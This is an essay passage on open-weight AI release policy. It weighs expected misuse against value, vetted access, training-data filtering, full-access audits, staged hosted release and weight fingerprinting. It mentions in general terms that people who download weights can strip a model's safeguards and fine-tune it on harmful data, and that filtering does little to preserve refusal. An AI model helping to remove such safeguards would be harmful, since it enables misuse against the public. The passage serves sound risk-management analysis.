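Under this rule, people can also agree about the most likely outcome but disagree about the decision. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the frontier model would cause 10 points of misuse a month and a 5% chance that it would cause 600. The average is 39.5 points a month, so a three-month restriction would prevent an average of 118.5 points. That justifies losing 100 points of value, even though the release would probably do little harm.

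If the chance of the worse outcome is 3% instead of 5%, the average over three months falls to about 83 points, and the developer should release the model. No existing test can distinguish a 3% chance from a 5% one. In such cases, the fact that a release is permanent is a reason to delay briefly if the developer expects to learn something important in the meantime, but it is a weaker reason to wait indefinitely.

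#### Partial access

A developer can also choose something between full release and full secrecy. Suppose that openly releasing the frontier model would produce 100 points of value and 60 points of harm from misuse over three months. If giving access only to vetted researchers preserves 60 points of the value and prevents 90% of the misuse, it prevents 54 points of harm and loses 40 points of value. Vetted access is then better than open release by 14 points, although keeping the model completely closed would be worse than open release by 40.

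This is the best argument for tiers, but it depends on how much value the vetting preserves. The 40 points of lost value must include the work lost when the developer turns away honest researchers. If vetting preserved only 40 points, the loss would be 60 and open release would again be better.

### Making open release safer

A developer can sometimes make an artefact less dangerous instead of restricting it. In a review of methods for managing open models, the UK AI Security Institute rates two as especially important: curating the training data, which reduces the risk, and full-access audits, which measure it. These ratings are the best guesses of its technical staff, who expect that future research could change them.

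#### Filtering the training data

Curating the data here means filtering out harmful subjects before training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. The institute, which took part in that research, says filtering is more than ten times as effective against harmful further training as defences added later. If filtering works, it lowers $M$ while preserving most of the model's value to honest users.

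Filtering harmful content out of training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and conclude that success may depend on the details of the method. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported investigating filters for some harmful content, but the institute notes that they have not made public the details or effectiveness of their current methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much protection a developer's filtering provides.

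Filtering has done little to protect tendencies such as refusal, and it has been less effective for narrow scientific topics than for whole scientific or technical fields. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, so a model that had never learned how software flaws work could not help anyone repair them.

Filters make mistakes too. O'Brien and colleagues' method removed many harmless documents. Web text is hard to filter because it comes in many languages and because whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may not discover that the filter missed something important until after a long and expensive training run, and would then have to start again. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

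A developer of a safety dataset can use the same idea on a smaller scale by removing the most dangerous entries before publication, as WMDP did with its questions. This is easier than filtering web text because people can read every entry. Removing entries doesn't help if the dangerous ones are the reason for making the dataset.

#### Full-access audits

Auditors who only send prompts to a model measure how it behaves with its safeguards in place. People who download the model can remove those safeguards, so auditors need the weights too. They can then train a copy on harmful data and measure what it can do. This gives a better estimate of the worst that users could achieve, which auditors can compare with what existing open models make possible to estimate the marginal risk of releasing the model.

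Few developers report such tests before release. Özcan and colleagues complain that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

An audit can still underestimate the danger. Auditors work for a limited time with the techniques they know, while people who have the weights can keep trying for years. AISI says its July tests probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to draw out their best performance. A model that passes an audit may also become more dangerous later, when someone gives it better tools or finds a better way to train it.

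An audit reduces harm only if the developer is willing to act on the result. The developer should write down before the audit which findings would lead it to delay or cancel the release. If it waits for the results, it will be deciding under commercial pressure, with a finished model and perhaps an announced release date.

Auditors could test safety datasets in a similar way. They could train one copy of a public model on the new dataset and another on data already available, then compare how much each copy can help with a specific harmful task. If both help about equally, the new dataset adds little risk. For a reward model, auditors would check whether it has abilities that public models lack.

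#### Watching a model before and after release

A developer can also offer a model through a hosted service first and publish the weights later. This lets the developer watch how people use the model while it can still change the safeguards or decide not to release the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights about a month later. A short trial may reveal common kinds of misuse, but people planning serious harm have good reason to wait for the weights, which they can run without anyone watching.

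Hidden marks in the weights can help investigators trace copies and altered versions after release. The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting, which is useful even though careful criminals can avoid it. If a model proves dangerous, the developer can offer a safer replacement, which honest users may adopt even though their old copies still work.
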